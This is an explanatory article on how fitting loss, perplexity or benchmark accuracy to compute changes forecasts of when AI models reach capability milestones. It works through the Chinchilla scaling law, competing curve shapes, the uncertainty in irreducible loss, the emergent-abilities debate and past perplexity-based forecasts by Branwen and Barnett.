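# How the Choice of Fitted Metric Changes Scaling-Law Forecasts of AI Capability Milestones

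## How a fitted scaling curve becomes a date

A scaling law is an equation that relates an AI model's performance to the resources that went into it: model size, training data, and computation. Researchers fit the equation to existing models and extend it to models that have not been built, mostly to plan training runs. A developer who can afford only one very large run wants to know beforehand how big the model should be and how well it will perform. Forecasters use the same curves to estimate when a model will reach a stated level of performance, called a *capability milestone*. If performance can be predicted from resources, and resources grow at a known rate, the curve implies a year for the milestone.

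That year depends on which measure of performance the forecaster fitted. The two main candidates, a model's error at predicting text and its score on tasks, behave very differently when extrapolated.

### Loss, perplexity and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) so that the actual next token gets a higher probability.

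The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The average error over text on which the model did not train is its *held-out loss*, and lower is better. *Perplexity* is the exponential of this loss, so either number can be calculated from the other. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, which means that the model's uncertainty is roughly that of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

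Losses from different developers are not directly comparable, because their models may split text into tokens of different lengths, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, noted that some constants in their fitted laws depend on the vocabulary for this reason and have no fundamental meaning. One remedy, used by Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) in *Small-Scale Experiments*, is to divide the error by the number of characters instead of tokens. Even with a common unit, pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this point while publishing the loss trend of Anthropic's models, a month after OpenAI published its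 own. He still considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining.

*Training compute*, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, C ≈ 6ND. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which works out the corrections, takes about four. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore needs about 5.9×10²³ FLOP.

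This formula covers only pretraining. That mattered little when legislators drafted the EU AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90–99% of total compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It matters more now that developers rely on reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

### The Chinchilla law

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that developers had been making their models too large and feeding them too little text. To test this they built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter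 Gopher, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. The law that took its name is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the *irreducible loss*, an estimate of the loss that even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite training data. The five constants E, A, B, α and β come from fitting the equation to finished training runs.

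Suppose now that a developer has a fixed budget C and may divide it freely between size and data. More parameters shrink the term A/N^α, but they leave room for fewer tokens, so B/D^β grows. The loss is lowest where these effects balance at the margin, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Together with C = 6ND, this condition makes the best N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). Substitute those back into the law, and both terms turn out to shrink at the same rate:

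L − E = K·C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β)

K collects the constants. L − E is the *reducible loss*, the part that more scale can remove. Along the compute-optimal path, it falls as a power law in compute, and a single exponent, γ, determines how fast.

Estimates of γ for the Chinchilla scaling law differ. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points by converting the colours of a published chart back into losses. Their refit did not match the published constants. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early, which was one reason for the mismatch. The refit has α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which gives γ ≈ 0.178, while the unrounded original constants give γ ≈ 0.155. Tenfold more compute removes about 34% of the reducible loss under the refit and about 30% under the original constants.

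Developers often depart from this path on purpose. The refit puts the optimum at around 20 training tokens per parameter, in line with Chinchilla itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that will serve a model to millions of users may prefer to train a smaller one for far longer, because it is cheaper to run. Two models with equal training compute can therefore have different losses, so a forecaster who knows only C must make an assumption about how developers will divide it between model size and training data.

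### Accuracy, and two ways to fit it

*Downstream accuracy* is the share of items that a model gets right on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or problems, other than next-token prediction. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a model that knows nothing still scores above zero. The standard correction rescales the score so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect paper stays at 1:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random)

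With four options and a chance rate of 25%, a raw accuracy of 62.5% becomes 50% after correcting for chance. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, estimate the chance rate by training ten very small models and averaging their scores, rather than from the number of options. The maximum score also needs checking, because some popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or wrongly labelled items, and no model can legitimately reach 100% on those benchmarks.

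A *direct fit* runs a curve straight from compute to the task score. Krajewski and colleagues propose a simple one for models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters:

−log Q′ = k/C^s

The constants k and s differ between benchmarks. The equation produces an S-shaped curve, in which accuracy rises slowly near chance, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the ceiling. An ordinary power law for accuracy cannot produce this shape. Unlike the law for loss, the equation has no irreducible term, because it assumes that enough compute would bring a perfect score.

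A *two-stage fit* uses one curve to predict an intermediate quantity, the *proxy metric*, from compute, and another, the *link function*, to predict the task score from the proxy. The proxy may be held-out loss or something closer to the benchmark. The developers of Llama 3, for instance, first predicted the (normalised) negative log-probability of the correct answer, then used an S-shaped link function to convert it to accuracy. A proxy can improve steadily in small models whose accuracy is still at chance, so small experiments yield usable data. Krajewski and colleagues object that errors compound, because a small error in the predicted loss carries into the link function, which adds its own error. A direct fit avoids this compounding by using only one curve, but models too small to do the task provide little data for it.

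### From a threshold to a year

To forecast a date, the forecaster picks a metric, sets a threshold on it, fits a curve to find the compute at which the metric will cross that threshold, and converts that compute into a date. Each step involves a choice.

The choice of threshold affects the forecast date. Under the direct law above, raising corrected accuracy from 90% to 95% roughly halves −log Q′, and so does raising it from 95% to 97.5%. Each step therefore multiplies the compute required by about the same factor, although the first gains five points and the second only two and a half. Defining "solving" a benchmark as 97.5% instead of 95% adds a full step to the wait. Loss has no customary pass mark, so the forecaster needs a separate argument for why any particular value should matter.

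The conversion itself is short. Let C₀ be the compute of today's largest training runs, C∗ the compute at which the curve reaches the threshold, and g the factor by which compute grows each year. After t years compute has reached C₀·g^t. Setting this equal to C∗ and solving gives

t = log(C∗/C₀)/log(g)

The logarithm can have any base. Only the ratio of C∗ to C₀ matters, so if both are off by the same factor of ten, the errors cancel.

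Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts g, the yearly growth factor for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020, at 5. If the milestone is a halving of the reducible loss, γ = 0.178 implies that compute must grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.178), or about 49, which takes t = log(49)/log(5) ≈ 2.4 years. With the older exponent of 0.155, the factor is about 88 and the wait is 2.8 years, so even this small change in the curve moves the date by more than four months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for g is 4 to 6, which gives a wait of between 2.2 and 2.8 years with the newer exponent.

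So far g counts only physical operations. Better algorithms and data also let developers reach a given level with less compute, which is how Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress. Multiplying training compute by this gain gives *effective compute*, and g should be its growth rate. If, for illustration, software halved the compute requirement every year, g would rise from 5 to 10 and the wait would fall from 2.4 years to 1.7. Estimates of the actual rate of software progress also depend on a metric. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, derives its estimate from many benchmarks joined on a single scale.

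The formula also treats g as constant, which it may not be. Part of the growth in compute has come from longer training runs, and runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic, that frontier systems will reach this limit around 2027, and that longer runs have supplied about a third of scaling progress since 2018. If that third disappeared and nothing replaced it, log(g) would fall by a third and the 2.4 years in the example would become 3.6. Developers may buy more chips instead. Some forecasts do not assume a constant g. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, for example, projects algorithmic progress, investment and hardware efficiency separately and lets the user adjust them.

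Fitting a score against calendar time avoids converting compute into dates, but extending the fitted line still assumes that compute will keep growing at its past rate, because that growth is built into the line's slope. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, examine this problem for one popular measure, the length of task that an AI agent can complete. That length has grown exponentially since 2019, along with compute, and they consider it unclear whether compute will keep growing at that pace through 2030.

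### Smooth or meaningful

The hardest choice is still the metric. Loss extrapolates smoothly, but its values have no obvious human meaning. Consider the milestone in the worked example. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, the largest training run it lists, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Under the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a compute-optimal model of that budget would have a loss of about 1.86, of which only 0.047 is reducible. Halving that remainder would take perplexity from roughly 6.45 to 6.30. Nothing in those two numbers tells a reader whether the later model could run a laboratory or draft a contract, or whether anyone would notice the difference. (The calculation also stretches a law fitted to models of at most some 16 billion parameters up to one of more than two trillion, and the standard error on E alone, 0.03, is over half of the reducible loss that remains.)

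Accuracy is easier to interpret than loss but harder to extrapolate. A score of 95% on a set of programming problems has a definite meaning, but accuracy can change irregularly with scale. Lourie and colleagues point to tasks on which performance stays flat and then jumps, gets worse with scale, or gets worse before it gets better. Forecasters also usually want to know more than a high score can establish. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) judge that it is unclear how either loss or benchmark scores relate to general intelligence.

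A two-stage fit forecasts loss, which changes smoothly, and then uses a link function to convert it into performance on a meaningful task. The link function is then the hard part, because forecasting a future milestone requires extending it to losses lower than any existing model has reached.

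## Why curves that agree today give different dates

A forecaster has to choose a shape for every curve extended beyond the data, whether it is a link function, a direct fit or a loss law. Curves of different shapes can almost coincide over the range of existing models and then diverge. The gap between the dates they give depends largely on how close the milestone is to the top of the scale or, for loss, to the bottom.

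### Three curves through one score

On an invented benchmark, guessing scores zero and the best current model scores 80%. Around that level, a tenfold increase in compute adds 10.3 points, a figure chosen to give the power law below a round exponent. The milestone is 95%. These numbers are illustrative, but the conversion from compute to years uses Epoch AI's estimate that compute grows fivefold a year.

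The simplest curve is a straight line in the logarithm of compute. It rises 10.3 points with each tenfold increase in compute, so gaining the remaining 15 points takes 1.46 tenfold increases, or 29 times as much compute.

On a logistic curve, the standard S-shape, the log-odds of the score Q, ln(Q/(1 − Q)), rise at a constant rate with the logarithm of compute. To match the benchmark's current slope, they must rise by 0.64 for each tenfold increase in compute. The log-odds are 1.39 at a score of 80% and 2.94 at 95%, so raising the score from 80% to 95% takes 2.43 tenfold increases, or 267 times as much compute.

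The third candidate is Krajewski and colleagues' direct law, in which −ln Q falls as a power of compute, where Q is the benchmark score. With an exponent of 0.25, this curve has the same score and slope today as the other two. Raising the score from 80% to 95% cuts −ln Q from 0.223 to 0.051, a factor of 4.35, which requires 4.35⁴, or about 358, times as much compute.

| Curve | To 85% | To 95% | To 99% |
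|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.1× (0.7 years) | 29× (2.1 years) | 71× (2.6 years) |
| Logistic | 3.5× (0.8 years) | 267× (3.5 years) | 99,000× (7.1 years) |
| Power law in −log Q | 3.6× (0.8 years) | 358× (3.7 years) | 243,000× (7.7 years) |

The dates for 85% differ by about a month. For 95% the spread is 19 months, and for 99% it is five years.

The straight line differs from the other two curves because it has no upper limit. It reaches 100% after 88 times more compute and keeps rising. The other two flatten near 100%, where the share of wrong answers falls as a power of compute. Halving that share takes about 12 times more compute on the logistic curve and 16 times more on the power law.

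Waiting for the next model would not show which curve is right. After one more tenfold increase in compute, which takes about 17 months at the assumed growth rate, the line predicts 90.3%, the logistic 88.4% and the power law 88.2%. A test of 1,000 questions has a sampling error of about one point at that level, so the result might count against the line but could not distinguish the logistic from the power law. Older models help little more, because at a tenth of today's compute the three curves give 69.7%, 67.8% and 67.2%.

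The forecaster also has to choose the highest score the curve can reach. Suppose faulty questions cap the invented benchmark at 96%. A power law with that ceiling, matched to the same score and slope, reaches 95% only after about 11,000 times more compute, which takes 5.8 years instead of 3.7. Krajewski and colleagues fitted ceilings to twelve benchmarks, and for seven of them the estimate stayed at 100%. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, the fitted ceiling was 94.7%, so this version of their law never reaches 95%, although the version without a ceiling does. The ceiling slightly improved predictions for larger models, cutting the average error on LAMBADA from 2.6 points to 1.7. On WebQS, a question-answering benchmark where all their models scored far from 100%, the same method gave a ceiling of 51%, which they consider unlikely to be correct.

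Real scores plotted against time can be just as ambiguous. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted several curves to the best score achieved to date on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and compared them by AIC, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra constants. Lower values are better. A logistic curve got 25.9, a Gompertz curve (an S-shape that levels off more gradually than it takes off) got 26.1, and a straight line got 27.0. These values are close, but the logistic curve levels off at 94% and never reaches 95%, while the line crosses 95%. The gap was larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where the logistic curve got 16.7 and the line got 29.6.

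The problem also arises with measures that have no maximum. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the *time horizon*, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR fitted an exponential curve, with the horizon doubling every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fits a logistic curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models. The inflection point of that curve, where growth starts to slow, falls on 6 June 2025, several months before the newest model in the data.

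The logistic's squared error was much smaller, 27 against 340 for METR's curve. But the comparison used the horizons themselves, which put METR's curve at a disadvantage because METR had fitted it to their logarithms. The logistic also has an extra constant, which makes a close fit easier. Ge and colleagues accept that the data alone cannot rule out either curve, and they offered theirs as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast. The horizons of later models did not level off as the logistic implied. By late 2026 the strongest models could often do software work that takes a skilled person a whole day.

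### The floor under the loss

Loss has a floor instead of a ceiling, and uncertainty about the floor has a similar effect. Solving the compute-optimal loss law for the compute needed to reach a target loss L∗ gives

C∗ = (K/(L∗ − E))^(1/γ)

With the published Chinchilla exponents, 1/γ is about 6.5, so halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute. The formula applies this same power to the target's distance from E, so it also magnifies any error in the estimate of E.

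If a target lies 0.10 nats (units of loss using natural logarithms) above the floor E, raising the estimate of E by 0.02 with K and γ unchanged reduces the gap to 0.08. The compute required then grows by a factor of (0.10/0.08)^6.5, or about 4.3, which is an 11-month delay if compute grows fivefold a year. Lowering E by 0.02 instead brings the date forward by nine months. Raising it by 0.05 multiplies the compute required by about 90, and raising it by 0.10 means that no amount of compute would reach the target. For a target 0.5 nats above the floor, raising E by 0.02 adds only about 30% to the compute required.

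In practice, changing the estimate of E also changes the fitted values of K and γ. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that estimating the floor adds uncertainty coupled to the curve's amplitude and slope. With a higher floor, the reducible loss must shrink faster for the curve to pass through the same points.

The two sets of Chinchilla constants are a real example. E is 1.69 in the original set and 1.82 in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, which also has a steeper slope. Between 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP, the compute-optimal losses calculated from the two sets differ by at most about 0.01, which is roughly the precision with which Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses off the published chart.

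The curves diverge at lower losses. A loss of 1.90 takes about 1×10²⁴ FLOP under the original constants and 2×10²⁵ under the refit, a gap of nearly two years at the current growth rate. A loss of 1.80 takes about 7×10²⁵ FLOP under the original constants, which is less than the estimated compute of Grok 4, so that milestone would already have passed. Under the refit, no amount of compute is enough to reach it.

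The refit is more trustworthy because it corrects the original fitting error, but 1.80 is less than one standard error (0.03) below its estimate of the floor, so even someone who accepts the refit cannot be confident that a loss of 1.80 is impossible.

More runs at small scale do not necessarily give a precise estimate of irreducible loss. Lourie and colleagues fitted the scaling law to separate samples of 128 small training runs. The resulting curves agreed well near the data, but their estimates of irreducible loss varied widely. Lourie and colleagues conclude that such estimates are unreliable until the loss begins to level off.

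The irreducible loss can even change which of two designs looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that normalise their internal signals before each processing step with transformers that do so afterwards. When each design's curve had its own irreducible loss, the second design appeared to overtake the first at some scale beyond those tested. When both curves shared one irreducible loss, the first design stayed ahead.

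### The ceiling in a two-stage fit

In a two-stage fit, the loss floor E sets a ceiling on accuracy. The link function g(L) converts loss to accuracy, which rises as loss falls. Loss stays above E at any finite amount of compute, so predicted accuracy stays below g(E), and the fit gives no date for a milestone above that level. With a straight-line link, accuracy = a + bL, the ceiling is a + bE.

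Suppose that a model with a loss of 1.90 scores 80%, and that the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 0.15 for each further drop of 0.01 in loss. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, accuracy can approach 93% but never pass it, so it never reaches the 95% milestone. Under the original constants, with the same link function, the ceiling is 99%, and accuracy reaches 95% after about 90 times more compute, or 2.8 years.

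A direct fit to the same models may give a third answer. Under the refit, accuracy on the two-stage curve rises by 8.2 points per tenfold increase in compute at the 80% mark. The direct power law with that score and slope reaches 95% after about 1,650 times more compute, or 4.6 years. Its equation fixes the ceiling at 100%, whereas the two-stage ceiling depends on an estimate of E. Lowering that estimate by one standard error, with the link function unchanged, raises the two-stage ceiling from 93% to almost 96%, which gives the 95% milestone a date it did not have before. Training experiments can test which method predicts better over a modest increase in scale, but the results are weak evidence about a ceiling that no model has approached.

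*LLMs on the Line* (2025) fits curves that relate a model's loss on one dataset to its loss on another. Each curve ends where both losses reach their estimated irreducible values. In a few cases, it could not fit a scaling law for loss because every available model had the same size or the same amount of training data, so it used the lowest observed loss as the irreducible loss. This is workable for describing existing models, but in a forecast it would mean assuming that no future model can achieve a lower loss than the best one so far.

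### Exact-match scoring and sudden rises

Unlike the smooth curves so far, some task scores stay near chance over a wide range of scale and then rise sharply. A forecaster who fits the flat part will expect no progress. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By their definition, extrapolating from the smaller models cannot predict it.

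Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule produces many of these jumps. Their argument begins with a model whose error per token falls smoothly as it grows. If its loss on a token is L, it gives the correct token a probability of p = e^(−L), which rises smoothly too. Now suppose that an answer consists of k tokens and earns credit only if every one is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of full credit is

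accuracy ≈ p^k

For an answer of 20 tokens, compare this with the number of wrong tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

The model improves steadily when measured by the last column, but goes from useless to good over a fairly short range of p when measured by the middle column. Errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but an approximation that treats them as independent reproduces the general shape of the published jumps.

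A small test exaggerates the effect. With p = 0.6, a model gets a 20-token answer entirely right about once in 27,000 attempts. On a test of 1,000 questions it will almost certainly score zero, and so will a model half as good.

The formula also implies later dates for tasks with longer answers. Taking logarithms gives −ln(accuracy) = kL, so if L falls as a power of compute, exact-match accuracy follows the same kind of law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted directly. Answer length k multiplies the constant in that law but doesn't change the exponent. If L falls as C^(−0.25), a 20-token task needs 20⁴ = 160,000 times as much compute as a one-token task to reach the same accuracy. If compute grows fivefold a year, the longer task reaches that accuracy 7.4 years later, even though the model predicts each token equally well in both tasks.

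Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer, the improvement became smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model performed above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k predicts.

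Their second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which other researchers had reported emergent abilities. If the jumps came from the models, they should appear under most reasonable scoring rules, but at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a hand-labelled list of claimed cases, two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92%. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise.

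Multiple-choice grade needs a different explanation from p^k, because answer length plays no part. A model may gradually raise the probability of the right option, but its grade on that question doesn't improve until that option becomes the most probable. If this happens on many questions at a similar scale, the overall score jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA, a family of Google models, showed such jumps. When they rescored these tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

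Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and rebuild images improved smoothly with size when judged by average error. When the researchers instead counted an image as rebuilt only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters also seemed to improve suddenly when they had to get every character in a sequence right.

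These experiments account well for sudden rises on tasks with long answers and all-or-nothing marking, and for some on multiple-choice tests, but they do not cover every case. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not ruling out emergent abilities in language models, and *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports jumps that remain when performance is measured with the Brier score.

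Their replacement metrics are also open to criticism. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that if a model answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724, it has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. Smooth progress in edit distance may therefore be weak evidence of progress in arithmetic. The survey also questions the formula used to screen BIG-Bench for emergence. The formula would not classify scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four increasingly large models as emergent, despite the obvious jump at the end.

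A smoother metric does not bring a milestone closer if the milestone requires complete answers, because a nearly correct sum is no use to someone who needs a correct one. For forecasting, Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics or test sets large enough to measure very low scores. A forecaster who extrapolates per-token accuracy, p, must still convert it into accuracy on the whole answer, which is p^k for k tokens, and this magnifies errors in p. If the forecast for p is 0.95 and the true value is 0.94 or 0.96, accuracy on a 20-token answer will be 29% or 44% instead of 36%.

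## Dates from perplexity trends

Several early forecasts for language models extrapolated the trend in text-prediction performance until it reached an estimate of "human level". This method needs a loss value that represents human ability, which usually comes from an experiment done in the early years of information theory.

### Shannon's bounds and a perplexity of 12

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon estimated the *entropy* of English, the average loss of an ideal predictor, in bits per character (1 bit is 0.69 nats). A subject who knew the preceding text guessed the next character, from 26 letters and the space, until they got it right. With about 100 characters of context, the first guess was right 80 times in 100.

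Let q_i be the share of characters that took i guesses. The entropy H then satisfies

Σ i(q_i − q_{i+1}) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ q_i log₂ q_i

The upper bound holds because the list of guess numbers carries the same information as the text. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses, could rebuild the text from the list. The lower bound requires an ideal guesser, though Shannon's rough calculations suggested that human guesses were good enough. With 100 characters of context, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Shannon warned of considerable sampling error, and his samples came from a single biography of Thomas Jefferson. In 1978 Cover and King had people bet on the next letter of the same text, which lowered the upper bound only to 1.25 bits, according to *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996).

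Perplexity per word is 2 raised to the power of bits per character times the average word length in characters. At 5.6 characters per word, Shannon's bounds correspond to perplexities of about 10 and 155, so a forecaster who uses "Shannon's estimate" as a target must choose a point in this wide range.

In *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance*, Shen, Oualil and colleagues (2017) used ratings of generated text to estimate the perplexity that would match human performance. They trained 24 models and had each one complete 400 newspaper sentences from the first eight words. 288 people rated the results, mixed with the original sentences, on a scale from "clearly unhuman" to "clearly human". A model's score was the ratio of top ratings to bottom ratings. The best model, with a perplexity of 33.6, scored 3.51, and the original sentences scored 7.95. A cubic curve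 fitted to the models' scores and extended to 7.95 gave a perplexity of 12, which is close to Shannon's lower bound. They concluded that language models needed 10 to 20 more years of research, which implies 2027 to 2037, but they gave no calculation for this estimate.

The figure of 12 is weak because it comes from extrapolating a curve far beyond the data, and *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) rejects it for that reason. The ratings were also noisy. One model with a perplexity of 35.9 was rated lower than another with a worse perplexity of 54.5.

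### Branwen's calculation

In 2020 a thread on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and rationality, asked where human level lay on the loss curves of GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. The writer Gwern Branwen answered with LAMBADA, the word-prediction test. GPT-3 had a perplexity of 3.0 on it, or 1.92 when given examples, while OpenAI had put humans at 1 to 2 without citing a source. Branwen guessed that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a human and asked how much compute would halve its loss on web text. He used a fitted law,

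L = 2.57·C^(−0.048)

with C equal to 3,640 for GPT-3 (in petaflop/s-days), which gives a loss of 1.73 nats per token. Reducing that to 0.86 takes 2.2 million times as much compute.

He then converted this factor into a date in two ways. The compute of the largest AI projects had been doubling every 3.4 months, so 22 doublings would take 6.3 years. That gave 2027, which he thought a little unlikely. The second method started from cost. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million, so the larger model would cost on the order of $10 trillion. If the cost of a given level of performance halved every 16 months, the larger model would cost about $1 billion after 18 years, in 2038. The 11-year gap comes entirely from the conversion, because the first date depends on budgets continuing to grow and the second on prices falling. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI now reports, compute would grow by the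 same factor in nine years, which gives 2029.

The target of 0.86 nats per token may be unreachable. At roughly four characters per token, it equals 0.31 bits per character, about half of Shannon's lower bound. If that bound is even roughly right for web text, no predictor could reach the target. Branwen's formula could still produce a date for it because the formula has no irreducible loss term.

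### Barnett's eight benchmarks

In 2021, Matthew Barnett made the most complete forecast of this kind. He argued that entropy tracks general progress in language modelling better than task benchmarks do, partly because people can game it only through easily detected cheating. He also cited Google's finding that human ratings of its chatbot Meena correlated strongly with perplexity.

His data came from Papers With Code, a website where users submitted benchmark results. He kept each text-prediction benchmark that had at least five record-setting papers and at least one result from 2020 or later. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the record loss over time and found the date when the line would reach 0.6 bits per character. He did this with two regressions. One used a single point for each new record, at its publication date. The other used a point every 14 days, set to the record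 at the time, so long-standing records counted more.

| Benchmark | One point per record | One point every 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | November 2021 | September 2022 |
| Text8 | March 2022 | March 2025 |
| WikiText-2 | June 2022 | October 2024 |
| Enwik8 | June 2022 | February 2023 |
| Hutter Prize | June 2022 | March 2025 |
| Penn Treebank, by word | July 2024 | September 2024 |
| One Billion Word | January 2029 | April 2027 |
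| Penn Treebank, by character | November 2034 | April 2035 |

With one point per record, the median date is June 2022 and the mean is December 2024. With a point every 14 days, the median moves to December 2024 and the mean to January 2026. Changing how often each record counts, without adding new data, therefore delays the median by two and a half years. The median also depends heavily on Wikipedia text, which makes up five of the eight benchmarks.

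Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of English text, gives a date of 2024 when scored by word and 2034 when scored by character. The gap must come from differences in which models people submitted to each leaderboard, when they submitted them, and how they prepared the text. Some versions of a corpus, for example, replace every rare word with a single marker, which makes the text easier to predict. The unit alone can't explain the gap, because if the same models had been scored both ways on identical text, converting their losses to bits per character would give one trend and one date.

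The corpus matters because some texts are more predictable than others. GPT-3's perplexity of 20.5 per word on Penn Treebank converts to 0.78 bits per character, while its 1.73 nats per token on web text converts to about 0.62. GPT-3 was years from the threshold by the first figure and had almost reached it by the second. A straight line from 0.78 in mid-2020 to 0.6 in July 2024 falls by about 0.04 bits a year, so raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 would bring the date forward by more than two years. Barnett tried other thresholds near Shannon's estimate and also found that they moved the result by a few years at most.

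No single threshold suits every corpus. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how well four models predict text as the context grows. With 100 characters of context, the loss on web text was within Shannon's bounds, but it was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters. The loss on poems was much higher than on web pages or Wikipedia and seemed to level off. Scheibner and colleagues could not tell whether these differences came from the texts or from the models' training data. Either way, an estimate based on 100 characters of context from a Jefferson biography is a poor guide to the entropy of Wikipedia for a model that uses thousands of characters of context.

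A straight-line fit also leaves out the lower limit on the loss. Barnett's lines continue past 0.6 bits to lower losses, which no model could achieve if 0.6 bits were the entropy of the text. He acknowledged that he had used linear regression blindly and that a better curve might give other dates, and he said the forecast was not his considered view. He concluded that either the trends would soon break down or human-level language models would probably arrive within a decade or two.

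### What happened on the predicted dates

Barnett's forecast was, on its face, very nearly right. On WikiText-103, 0.6 bits per character is a perplexity of about 10 if words average 5.6 characters. The 2019 model Megatron had already reached 10.81. In December 2021, a month after Barnett's date, *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) reported 3.92, or about 0.35 bits per character.

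The system behind that score, Retro, looks up similar passages in a database while predicting. With a database of Wikipedia text, it had a perplexity of 18.97. The score of 3.92 required a database of 1.8 trillion tokens, which partly overlapped with the test text despite attempts to remove duplicates, so Retro could copy some of that text. A larger version answered 45.5% of questions correctly on a question-answering benchmark, while the best rival system answered 54.7%, so retrieval had not made Retro unusually capable in general.

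Under a stricter rule that counts only models trained without extra data, the threshold had still not been crossed 15 months after the predicted date. A 2021 question on the forecasting site Metaculus applied this rule to the WikiText-103 record on 14 February 2023, which was a perplexity of 14.8, or about 0.69 bits per character. Whether the threshold was crossed in 2021 depends on whether to count models trained on other text, which include all large language models.

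For Wikipedia text measured by the byte, most of the forecast dates fell between 2022 and early 2023. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used the equivalence between prediction and compression to test Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.9% of their original size, or 0.71 bits per byte. But the test split the text into pieces of 2,048 bytes and gave the model no memory of earlier pieces, which raises the loss, and a larger model might have done better. The 8.9% also excludes the size of the model itself; if that were included, the compressed file would be 14 times as large as the original.

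By 2024 few people were watching these records. In Metaculus' *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model*, 15 forecasters gave a median of 14.7 for the word-level Penn Treebank record at the end of that year. Their middle range ran from 9.0, past Barnett's threshold, to 20.3, barely better than GPT-3 in 2020.

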